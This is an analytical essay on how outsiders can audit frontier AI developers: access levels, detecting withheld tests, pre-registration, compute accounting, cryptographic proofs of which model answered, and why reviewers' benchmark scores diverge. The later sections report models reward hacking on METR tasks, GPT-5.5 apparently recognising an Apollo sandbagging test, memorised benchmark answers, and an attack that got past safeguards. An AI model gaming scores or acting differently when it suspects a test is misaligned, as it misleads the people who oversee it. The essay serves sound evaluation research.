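An audit of an AI developer would not cover everything that customers build with its models. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that one model can underpin many systems with different risks. An auditor at OpenAI can't inspect every bank and hospital that uses the company's models, so some of those customers would need audits of their own.

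### Outside assessment "where appropriate"

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, supports outside assessment "where appropriate", to complement a company's own testing rather than replace it. In its August 2025 report, the Forum cautions that few organisations can do the work, because it takes people who understand both AI and a field such as biology or computer security. Assessors may also see dangerous or commercially valuable information, so the Forum wants them to show that they can protect it and to receive only what they need.

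The Forum also considers assessment methods immature. There are no common technical standards for testing frontier models, so different assessors' results are hard to compare. Repeating a company's tests also takes a lot of time and computing power. A company racing its competitors would worry that outside assessments would delay its releases, though the Forum doesn't make this argument.

These difficulties are real, but immature methods also weaken the developer's own tests. If nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company's reassurance has no better basis than an outsider's, and the company has more to gain from giving it.

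The shortage of assessors is a good reason to send them where the risks are greatest, but not to let developers decide where that is. The Forum suggests that limited confirmation of the developer's work may be enough when a model is far from a dangerous threshold. But developers usually measure that distance with their own tests, so a company that underestimated its model would also have grounds for a lighter review.

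Security justifies vetting assessors and restricting how they handle documents. But an assessor who receives only what is needed to repeat a known test is unlikely to discover a test the company left out. Brundage and colleagues have similar concerns about secrecy and expertise, but conclude that auditors need deep access.

Some of the Forum's own observations support them. It reports that repeating tests often reveals subtle but important problems, such as mistakes in the original test or a model that is surprisingly sensitive to small changes in wording. Its list of common flaws in developers' reasoning includes "selective use of supportive data while dismissing contradictory findings". The report covers assessments that developers arrange, not regulatory compliance or wider auditing, so it is not a case against compulsory audits.

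### What would settle the argument

If audits work, they should sometimes lead companies to change important decisions. If the critical scholars are right, companies will mostly go ahead as planned and mention the audit in the announcement. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that the most useful changes will be to products, monitoring and other organisations' defences, so counting only changes to models would miss them.

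British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed, but some of the fixes took little money or effort, so they are weak evidence that audits hold developers accountable. A postponed launch or a decision to keep a model in-house would be better evidence, though it would still be hard to show that the audit was the cause. HireVue, for example, dropped facial analysis after both an audit and a complaint. The audit's effect would be easier to identify if companies recorded their plans before it began and auditors later reported what had changed.

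The two sides also disagree about what auditors will publish. Supporters expect some findings to seriously embarrass the company, while sceptics expect clean reports or criticism mild enough for the company to tolerate. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report partly supports each side, because it rejected the report's evidence but accepted its conclusion.

A long run of clean reports would be suspicious. If 30% of audited systems have a serious fault and auditors find half of those faults, 15% of audits should produce an adverse finding, and the chance that 20 independent audits all come out clean is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. If that happened, serious faults might be rarer than assumed, auditors might be missing more of them, or somebody might be withholding bad results. To detect missing reports, outsiders would need to know how many audits had started, and METR's four-company pilot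 did not reveal that number.

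## Whether reviewers can tell that the record is complete

A single audit can have missing results too. An auditor might read 200 reassuring test results without knowing that the developer ran another ten tests and withheld the results. The auditor also needs to know that the results come from the model people are using. An auditor who has to take the developer's word on both points can tell readers little beyond what the system card already says.

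As of December 2026, auditors can rarely confirm that they have seen every test. Tools for confirming which model produced an answer have improved quickly this year but are still mostly research projects.

### What each kind of access can show

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) classify access by how far inside a system the reviewer can see. With black-box access, the reviewer can only send prompts and read the answers. With white-box access, the reviewer can inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers information about the system, such as its code, its training data and the developer's own test results.

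Black-box access can itself be shallow or fairly deep, so the table below has two rows for it.

| What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer can conclude | What the reviewer still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The product failed, or did not fail, on the prompts tried | Whether the model or a separate filter stopped a bad answer |
| Queries with safeguards off and reasoning visible | Roughly what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | Whether better methods would draw out more |
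| The model's internals | Whether retraining or stronger attacks bring out a hidden ability | What the developer tested and found |
| Company records and staff | Which tests the records contain, and how managers responded | Whether the records are complete |

A reviewer can prove by querying a model that it has a fault, but not that it has none. Suppose a reviewer tests 3,000 prompts drawn at random from real use and gets no dangerous answers. If the model failed on one in 1,000 such prompts, there would be only about a 5% chance of this result (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the true rate is probably lower. But a service that handles a billion prompts a day could still fail hundreds of thousands of times a day. The sample may also contain none of the strange prompts that an attacker would try.

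A reviewer who can switch off the safeguards and read the model's reasoning learns more from the same number of queries. If the model gives a useless answer about a pathogen, for example, its reasoning may show whether it lacked the knowledge or was refusing to help.

A reviewer with access to a model's internals can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a bad answer, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models, then tried them on the closed ones. The internals can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. For example, if no classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether a user was liberal or conservative, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to suit the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods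 are still imperfect.

Developers have argued against such deep access. While the EU was drafting its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways than reading source code to verify a system's performance, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for queries. It argues that they are the minimum for an informative audit, because they provide concrete evidence about the system and show how it would behave in practice. On this view, documents alone would fall short of the minimum and queries alone would only just meet it, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument.

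An auditor could find the ten missing tests only through the company's records and staff. Querying the model or examining its internals would not help, because even a reviewer who examined every number inside a model would not learn what the developer had found when testing it.

In January, Charnock and colleagues reported that outside evaluators could mostly only query the models, sometimes seeing their reasoning, and usually had days rather than weeks. Evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, while under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. No outside evaluator had yet tried full access to the internals of a closed model. These findings come from public documents, so some private arrangements may have been better.

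Evaluators also often could not verify what developers told them. For example, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A false attestation would have been risky for OpenAI, but METR could not tell from the attestation which tests OpenAI had run.

Access has since improved, though METR still did not try Anthropic's unreleased models this autumn. Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access does not seem to replace another, because some faults are very hard to find through queries even with all the training data. METR told readers which important evidence it could not discuss, but it could not have listed evidence it never saw.

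### Registering a test before running it

Drug companies have to register many of their trials in advance. Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose in *PREP-Eval* that AI evaluators likewise register the goals, design and plan of each test. Evaluators could still change the plan but would have to document and justify the change. The researchers note that recent system cards from some of the largest developers contain very little about whether the company ran benchmarks it did not report.

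Hardly anyone registers AI tests yet. Reuel and colleagues' database of 635 benchmarks has a field for a link to a registered plan, and the field is empty for every benchmark. A plan that a developer had registered privately would not appear there.

Registration works only if the developer doesn't already know the result, which is hard to prove when a test takes an afternoon. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) solves this problem by registering tests for models that don't exist yet. (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result.) The researchers first tried their tests on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered their data, 11 configurations and rules for interpreting the results, and then waited for new models. They ran their main analysis on the first eligible one, Grok 4.20, and repeated it on five later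 models.

A developer could similarly register its safety tests with an outside body before it starts training a model. Because the model would not exist yet, the developer could not have seen the results before registering the tests, even if they run quickly.

But the register would include only planned tests. Engineers often discover something worrying while investigating something else, and a developer could withhold that result without departing from its registered plan.

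### Sampling from a log

A log of every run would include these accidental discoveries. Suppose a developer logs 200 test runs, and ten of them do not appear in anything it has published. To check a run, the reviewer has to open the raw results and work out which published figure, if any, includes them. This takes time, so the reviewer checks 30 runs chosen at random.

To miss all ten, the reviewer would have to draw all 30 from the 190 published runs. The chance of that is:

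(190/200) × (189/199) × … × (161/171) ≈ 0.19

The reviewer finds at least one unpublished run about 81% of the time. One is enough to show that the published record is incomplete, and the reviewer can then ask about the rest. If only one result is unpublished, it is much harder to find, even though it might be the most important.

| Runs checked, out of 200 | Chance of finding at least one of 10 unpublished runs | At least one of 2 | The only one |
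|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 81% | 28% | 15% |
| 60 | 97% | 51% | 30% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 75% | 50% |

All these figures assume that the log is complete. If the developer had left the ten runs out, the log would hold 190 runs, all of them published, and the reviewer would have no chance of finding an unpublished run even after checking all 190. The 81% figure would be worthless, and it could do harm if the reviewer cited it as evidence that nothing was missing.

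### Checking the log against computing records

Financial auditors have the same problem when they look for debts that a company has left out of its accounts. They can't find a missing entry by checking the existing ones, so they start from other evidence, such as suppliers' invoices, and see whether the accounts include it. An AI auditor could start from computing records, since every test uses chips.

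If the developer rents its chips, another company keeps some of these records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how auditors could work out how much computing each customer used from a cloud provider's allocation logs, bills and usage figures. The proposal is meant to enforce American export rules, but the same records could help an auditor check a developer's account of its own work. A developer that owns its data centres would keep the records itself, so the auditor would again have to trust it or find a way to check the hardware.

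The auditor could then add up everything the developer says it used the chips for and compare the sum with the total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this compute accounting and says declared uses should ideally add up to 100%. In practice, some gaps have innocent causes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that officially took 10²⁵ operations but really used 1.5 times as many, because the chips repeated some calculations to save memory.

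Both papers are mainly about large-scale AI development, and the method suits large training runs much better than tests. A developer that runs 10,000 chips for a 30-day month uses 7.2 million chip-hours. Even if it can account for 99% of them, 72,000 remain unexplained, which is enough for 1,800 tests that each use eight chips for five hours (40 chip-hours).

Brundage and colleagues similarly expect good compute accounting to reveal undisclosed major training runs at the third of their assurance levels. They think small hidden jobs can be detected only at the fourth level, which nobody can yet achieve.

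Lists of individual jobs would be more useful than totals. An auditor could pick jobs from the records of the software that schedules work on the chips and ask to see the matching entries in the test log. Picking at random would rarely find a missing test, because most jobs have nothing to do with testing. If the ten missing tests were among 100,000 jobs, a random sample of 30 would include one of them about 0.3% of the time. The auditor would have to narrow the list first, perhaps to jobs that ran the model in question during the month before release.

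The developer would also have to hand the records over, and auditors working by invitation can't count on that, as METR found at Anthropic.

### Committing to results before anyone knows them

Some test plans are too dangerous to publish, but cryptography lets the developer commit to a plan without revealing it. The developer runs the plan, together with some random text, through a program called a hash function, and publishes the short string of characters it produces. Nobody can recover the plan from the string, but if the developer later shows the plan and the random text to a reviewer, the reviewer can run the same function and check whether the strings match. Changing even one word of the plan would produce a different string.

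Opening the published string proves that the plan has not changed since the developer published it, but a developer could publish ten strings, each committing to a different plan, and later open only the most flattering. A register of commitments must therefore number them and require the developer to open every one, at least to a reviewer.

The register also has to be hard to alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a log to which people can only add entries. Each new state of the log has a hash that depends on all the earlier entries, so anyone who has kept an old hash can detect a later deletion or change. Web browsers already rely on similar logs to catch fraudulent security certificates.

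Reviewers can catch unpublished tests only if the developer makes an entry before each run starts. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes this for AI agents that do research. An independent authority would anchor the records before the work begins, which would expose missing runs and substituted models. In the earlier example, the ten unpublished tests would appear as runs that started but had no published result. The reviewer could list them without sampling.

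This would still fail if an engineer could run a test without making an entry. One remedy is to build logging into the system that runs the tests. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), auditors and developers load the model, the test questions and the audit software into secure hardware, which keeps each side's secrets from the other. The hardware runs the test and signs the results, which go into a public registry. The researchers built a prototype with Meta's Llama 3.1. People could trust the registered results, but the developer could still have run the same test privately first on ordinary chips. To rule that out, every computer capable of running the model would need similar logging, which is roughly what Brundage and colleagues have in mind for their highest level.

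### Proving which model gave an answer

The system that a reviewer tests may differ from the one that people use, sometimes just because the developer kept working on it.

Outsiders can sometimes detect that a service's model differs from the published one by comparing the two models' answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the weights Meta had published. That comparison required the weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

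Outsiders may only be able to narrow down which model they are using. In August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha appeared on the website OpenRouter without its maker's name. Three days later, *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) correctly placed it in the GLM-5 family. The model was GLM-5.3-Flash, a new design that shared that family's way of dividing up text, and the paper's method could not identify the exact version. An auditor would need to identify the exact version to check whether the public is using the one that passed the tests.

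Cryptographic proofs can show that an auditor tested the same model the public uses. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like the commitment to a test plan. It then supplies a proof with each answer, which anyone can use to check that those weights produced that answer from that prompt. A proof is zero-knowledge if it does this without revealing the weights. If the auditor's results and the public's answers both came with proofs tied to the same commitment, nobody would have to trust the developer about which weights it had used.

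Cost has been the main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) rated them as still needing research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them. It estimated that for frontier models they would cost orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable.

That is still true of proving every answer, but proving a sample now looks affordable. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a proof covering 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) from Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model. The proof cost about 6.4 cents and took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. Proving every answer at that rate would be far too expensive for a service with a billion users, but an auditor would pay only about $64 for proofs of 1,000 randomly chosen requests of that length.

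Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 of them. Anthropic's FlashProve system hides the weights and works on a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, though an optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser standard.

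Both systems produce proofs about a slightly modified version of the model. Ordinary AI services use approximate decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary from one run to the next, so the proofs rely on a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For the newer Qwen3 models, its scores on two standard benchmarks were within two percentage points of the original's, so it is not a bad substitute. But the proofs would describe what people get only if the developer served that version to the public.

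Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, considers this a fundamental problem because an honest company using ordinary arithmetic would sometimes be unable to prove its own answers. Song's alternative checks a random sample of the calculations without changing the service, and it allows for rounding errors. It also covers the hidden instructions that a company gives its model. With the default settings, however, its guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation or of the generated text is wrong. The largest complete demonstrations so far use models far smaller than frontier models.

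Some methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees. In one, the company commits to a record of the model's internal activity as it answers, and the checker asks to see a few random parts. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that a sufficiently different model should produce different activity, so the checker will probably notice a substitution. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof by an older system took 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B. In a similar scheme, from *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the customer recomputes selected parts inside secure hardware. This moves some trust from the developer to the chip maker, which is probably an improvement because the chip maker has less to gain from a flattering test result.

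None of these proofs shows that the auditor has seen every test. They also start from a finished model, so they don't show how the developer trained it. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that laws increasingly use the amount of training computation to decide which models to regulate, but that enforcement depends on companies reporting the figure themselves.

### Testing the auditors

The best way to find out whether auditors can detect missing tests would be to hide some on purpose. A developer's security team could choose 20 real test runs, leave them out of the log it gives the auditor, and give a list of them to a referee. The auditor would know that the trial was happening but not how many runs were missing, and would work with its usual time and access.

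An auditor that found 18 of the 20 omissions could reasonably tell the public that a developer would struggle to hide a test from it. An auditor that found none would probably be catching fewer than one omission in seven, since even at that rate it would find at least one of the 20 about 95% of the time. Its statement that it had seen all the tests would then add little to the developer's own assurance. A company with something serious to hide would try harder than a team running an exercise, so even a good result would somewhat overstate the auditor's ability to detect real omissions.

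Such a trial would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, and that their two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. The trial would fit easily into an early pilot of those levels.

Regulators could provide evidence from real cases. If the EU's AI Office used its powers to demand a full list of the tests a company had run on a model, it could check whether any were missing from the list an invited auditor had received. Matching lists would not prove that the auditor's was complete, because the company could have left the same test off both.

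## Whether two reviewers would reach the same result

Two auditors could see every test a developer ran and still reach different conclusions. One might give the model more time, for example, or reject an answer that the other would accept. If a regulator limited the capabilities of released models, a developer could pass or fail depending on which auditor it got.

Reviewers are most likely to reach different results when they test agents, AI systems that use tools and work through a task in many steps. A reviewer has to decide which tools the agent gets, how long it may work and what counts as finishing the task, and each decision can change the score.

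### One benchmark, several tests

SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, became a standard way for developers to show how well their models could program. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. To build the benchmark, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems from an older set and kept 500.

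Developers ran SWE-bench Verified in different ways, yet people compared the published scores as if the tests were the same. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500, dropped the planning tool and switched off the model's reasoning. It averaged five runs for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 for Opus 4.6, with reasoning back on, then five again for Opus 4.7. From o3-mini onwards, OpenAI used 477 problems and averaged four runs. Google averaged ten runs for Gemini 3, apparently on the full set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results for the 484 problems that Epoch, an outside tester, had validated on its own system.

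The number of runs matters least, because averaging more of them makes a score steadier without systematically raising or lowering it. Suppose a model always solves 350 of the 500 problems, never solves 70 and has an even chance on each of the other 80. Its true average is 78%, and the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points for a single run and 0.4 for an average of five.

Leaving problems out can shift the score in one direction, and averaging more runs doesn't correct the shift. The table shows the two extremes for the same model.

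| Problems used | Score if the model never solves the omitted ones | Score if it always solves them |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 489 | 79.8% | 77.5% |
| 484 | 80.6% | 77.3% |
| 477 | 81.8% | 76.9% |

The effect is probably in between, because a tester who drops problems that won't run properly will lose some easy and some hard ones. Still, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark, so an error of two or three points could easily put the wrong model in first place.

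How a tester combines runs can matter far more. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Over five attempts, its average score is 60%, its most frequent answer is right 68% of the time, and at least one attempt is right 99% of the time. A tester could legitimately report any of these three figures. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers for o1 but the most common of only eight for o3.

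OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why even testers who matched every setting would have had trouble with SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the bug report never mentioned. In another, the report described one bug and the tests checked for three. Faults like these affected at least 16% of the benchmark's problems, so a model that relied only on the bug reports would have struggled to score much above 84%.

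Some models could pass faulty problems because they had memorized the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Two reviewers could therefore have reached the same score even though it partly measured memorization.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. Anthropic nevertheless published a score for Claude Opus 4.7.

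### Which successes count

METR measures AI agents by their "time horizon", which expresses the difficulty of the tasks they can do as the time those tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks to establish how long they take a person. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and the time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. Task length is measured in human time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

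A simple version of the curve assumes that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. The chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is then

*P* = *h* / (*h* + *t*),

where *h* is the time horizon. An agent with a 13-hour horizon would complete 68% of six-hour tasks (13/19), and one with a six-hour horizon would complete half of them.

METR's test of GPT-5.4 produced both of these horizons. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the model's successes first implied a horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had achieved some of them by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. The estimate fell to about six hours once METR counted only genuine successes. In the simple version of the curve, rejecting about a quarter of the successes on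 six-hour tasks would produce the same drop.

The gap was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. On the simple curve, these horizons correspond to a 41% and a 94% chance of completing a 16-hour task.

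Counting cheating as success is hard to defend as a measure of programming skill. But counting it as failure may understate the model's skill, because it might have solved the problem properly if the shortcut had not been there. The best solution is to remove the shortcut and run the task again, though a capable model may find another. Otherwise, a tester can publish the scores under both rules so readers can see how much the result depends on the choice.

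Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as cheating. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged ones. Another organisation might flag different runs or be more tolerant of an unusual solution. The two organisations could compare their judgements by separately scoring the same recorded runs, which would take much less work than repeating the whole test.

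### How much effort to allow

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. OpenAI reports that raising a model's token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. At the upper figure, a model that had completed ten steps of an attack would complete about 16.

Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so the institute had found a lower bound on what the models could do. A reviewer with a bigger budget would probably have reported a higher score, and both scores would have been correct for the tests that produced them. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance with a particular harness and budget, not as the most the model can do.

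A low score can also hide a danger if an attacker can afford to keep trying. Suppose a model breaks into a network in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50. An attacker would need 50 attempts on average to succeed, which would cost $2,500. One reviewer might call the model unreliable because it rarely succeeds, while another might call it dangerous because a success costs only $2,500. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

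The harness can change the score even with the same budget. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, a method of keeping the important information as a long session grows. A tester who left this feature out would underestimate the model.

### When the model suspects a test

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly. It put the model in a situation where it appeared that a high score might lead developers to block its release or make it unlearn knowledge. OpenAI reports that the model still scored 100% on both versions of one test and 99.6% on another.

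Apollo could also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of the samples from the sandbagging test, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model thought someone was testing its alignment, compared with none in the versions without the threat. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave honestly for that reason, so the near-perfect scores are weaker evidence of how it would act in ordinary use.

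A reviewer who saw only the model's answers would have been too reassured. A larger budget would not solve this, because running the same test a thousand times would not show how the model behaves when it has no indication that it is being tested. Reading the model's reasoning helps, but a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

### The same harness or the best one

Testers often can't use one test both to get comparable scores and to find out the most each model can do. They should give every model the same harness to get comparable scores, but the harness that suits it best to find out the most it can do.

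Suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 50% in a shared harness, but A scores 62% and B scores 70% when each runs in the harness its developer recommends. The choice of harness then changes which model ranks higher. If the danger threshold were 65%, a reviewer who used only the shared harness would wrongly clear model B.

OpenAI's answer is that testers should first decide what they want to claim and then choose the harness.

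| Claim | Harness that OpenAI recommends | Danger of choosing badly |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do a task | The strongest credible one, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | A dangerous model looks safe |
| One model is better than another | The same harness, or fixed set of harnesses, for both | A difference in tools looks like a difference between models |
| Safeguards will stop an attacker | One that supports the strongest credible attack within a stated budget | Safeguards that stop amateurs seem secure against experts |

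This rule is sensible, and it explains how two competent reviewers can publish different scores without either making a mistake. It does not make the first or third kind of test easy to reproduce, because "strongest credible" depends on the tester's skill and patience. A team with a month will usually find a better method than a team with a week. The team with a week can honestly report that it got 50%, but it cannot know how much it missed.

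METR compromises by choosing from a small set of harnesses. It tries them on a few development tasks, picks one that suits the model and then runs a separate, larger set of test tasks. This tailors the setup to each model somewhat without METR having to design a harness from scratch, although a developer might still get better results from its own model.

A tester with enough money can avoid the choice by running both versions and publishing both scores. A large gap between the scores would suggest that the shared harness was limiting the model's performance.

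### Guidance and tools from the developer

OpenAI sends outside testers specific advice on getting the best performance from its models. It also asks those who test capabilities to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. OpenAI knows its models better than anyone, and many customers will use them through Codex. Testers can go beyond the baseline, which OpenAI calls a "common floor".

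Sharing advice makes outside testers' results more consistent, but it also makes their agreement less informative. If the advice omits a useful method, every tester who follows it may underestimate what the model can do in the same way. Three organisations could then report similar scores that appear to confirm one another but reflect the same mistake.

OpenAI would welcome a high score for programming but not for helping with biological weapons. A developer with those incentives could put more work into advising testers on programming than on biology, without telling them anything false. Testers could guard against this by trying their own methods before reading the developer's advice, then reporting how much the advice improved the score.

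OpenAI suggests the open-source version of Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing models from different companies. Anyone can inspect the code, but OpenAI may have trained its models to work well with Codex, which could give them an advantage over Claude or Gemini. Claude Code could favour Anthropic's models for the same reason. Running every model in both harnesses, and in one that no model developer built, would show how large these advantages are.

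AISI's test of GPT-5.5 suggests that a review can produce an unflattering result even when the developer helps. OpenAI provided a set of malicious cybersecurity requests, and the institute's experts used Codex to build a custom harness that applied one method of attack to each request. The attack got past the model's safeguards across the whole set. But because OpenAI chose the requests, the test could not show how the safeguards would handle dangers OpenAI had not thought of.

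### Guidance for testers

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance for outside testers. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers tests that software can grade, often with another AI model as the judge. It builds on AI 800-2, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and takes three aims from it. A test should allow fair comparisons, resemble real use and not cost too much.

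The guidance is broadly consistent with OpenAI's position on harnesses. Testers should always score answers the same way, but whether to keep the prompts and settings the same depends on what they want to learn. They should keep full logs of the model's answers and the judge's decisions, and record the exact model version and which company was running it, since that can change the answers.

Testers who try many prompts, keep the one that works best and report its score on the same questions inflate that score, just as they would by choosing the best of ten models. The guidance calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends that testers look closely at two to five questions, use 70% to 80% of the rest for adjustments and keep 20% to 30% for the final score.

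Scoring a model only on questions kept back for a final test makes the score fairer but less precise. A benchmark with 500 questions would leave only about 100 to 150 for that test. For a model that gets 80% of them right, the standard error would rise from 1.8 points to between 3.3 and 4. Two reviewers who drew different questions could easily differ by five points by chance. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and testers with very large benchmarks can keep more questions back.

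Another recommendation is that testers detect badly configured models by checking that early results roughly match the scores published by the developer or others, and investigating large differences. This will catch real faults, but it could also make reviewers agree too much. A tester who looks for errors only when the score is lower than the developer's will tend to correct errors that lower the score and keep those that raise it. Testers should check just as carefully when their results match.

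The guidance's larger weakness is that it leaves out agents, tests of safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave, although, according to the guidance, many of its practices also apply to agents. METR's time horizons, AISI's cyber ranges and Apollo's sandbagging test therefore fall outside its main subject. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network plans to focus particularly on agents next.

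Other groups are also working on standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers, has one called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. These conditions help readers judge a test but do not specify how testers should score it. OpenAI takes part in the main international standards committee on AI and in a consortium led by NIST. The EU's Code of Practice already requires evaluations to be reproducible, so its signatories have a legal reason to want more precise standards.

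A more ambitious proposal would have an outside organisation run every benchmark that a developer publishes at launch. The developer would submit its model at least a week before launch and choose the tests. The organisation would run them by a standard method, and also in the developer's own harness if asked, then publish all the results on launch day. Until such organisations exist, developers could agree on a shared method for public benchmarks and use it to retest their older models.

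This would remove most of the differences in the SWE-bench Verified scores, and it would happen before launch, unlike the reruns by Epoch and others. But a week may be too short to test agents, because METR usually takes one or two weeks to estimate a time horizon. The developer would also still choose the tests, so it could leave out any it expected to do badly on.

### What crash tests do better

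Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings for new cars in Europe since 1997. A Volvo earned the top rating within five months, although carmakers had complained that the tests were too severe for any car to do so. Every car in a given year goes through the same tests, so a buyer can compare a Volvo with a Renault without relying on either company's account of its own testing.

Euro NCAP has made its tests harder many times, and it tells buyers not to compare ratings from different periods. A five-star car from 2010 might get far fewer stars today. AI testers could improve a benchmark as often as necessary, provided they number each version and do not chart old and new scores together as if they were comparable.

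METR (2026) did something close to this in January, when it changed its tasks and testing software and named the result Time Horizon 1.1. It retested 14 of the 33 models for which it had published estimates under the first version, and the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. Some of the others were no longer available, and some very old ones would have needed a different harness. Outsiders can't retest a closed AI model unless the developer keeps it available, whereas Euro NCAP could buy a 1997 Rover 100 twenty years later and crash it in the same test as a new Honda.

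Carmakers can also design for the test. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had been testing crashes affecting one front corner only on the driver's side. In 2016 it ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had protected drivers well, and only one earned its top rating. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on a well-known benchmark without making it better at similar work, so a standard test also needs some questions that change without warning.

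A car normally behaves the same in a laboratory as on the road, but no testing organisation can ensure that an AI model does. Some Volkswagens did detect emissions tests, but only because engineers had written software to cheat. GPT-5.5 seems to have recognised Apollo's test without anyone having programmed it to do so.

### Why measurement is getting harder

As models improve, they complete nearly every task in a test, leaving little to measure. METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. On a 16-hour task, the simple curve gives an agent with a 66-hour horizon an 80% chance of success and one with a 270-hour horizon a 94% chance. On ten such tasks, the first would complete eight on average and the second between nine and ten, so luck could reverse their order.

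Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to this limit in February. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned against reading too much into the figure. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," he wrote, according to Understanding AI.

Longer tasks would help, but someone has to measure how long they take a person. METR has had to estimate some of these times without a completed human attempt. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. METR normally averages the times of successful attempts. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would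 move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The trend was much steadier, and the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that doubled every human time would also double every horizon, leaving the rate of growth the same. Reviewers who disagreed about a model's horizon could therefore still agree on how fast models were improving. However, the trend would also be distorted if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

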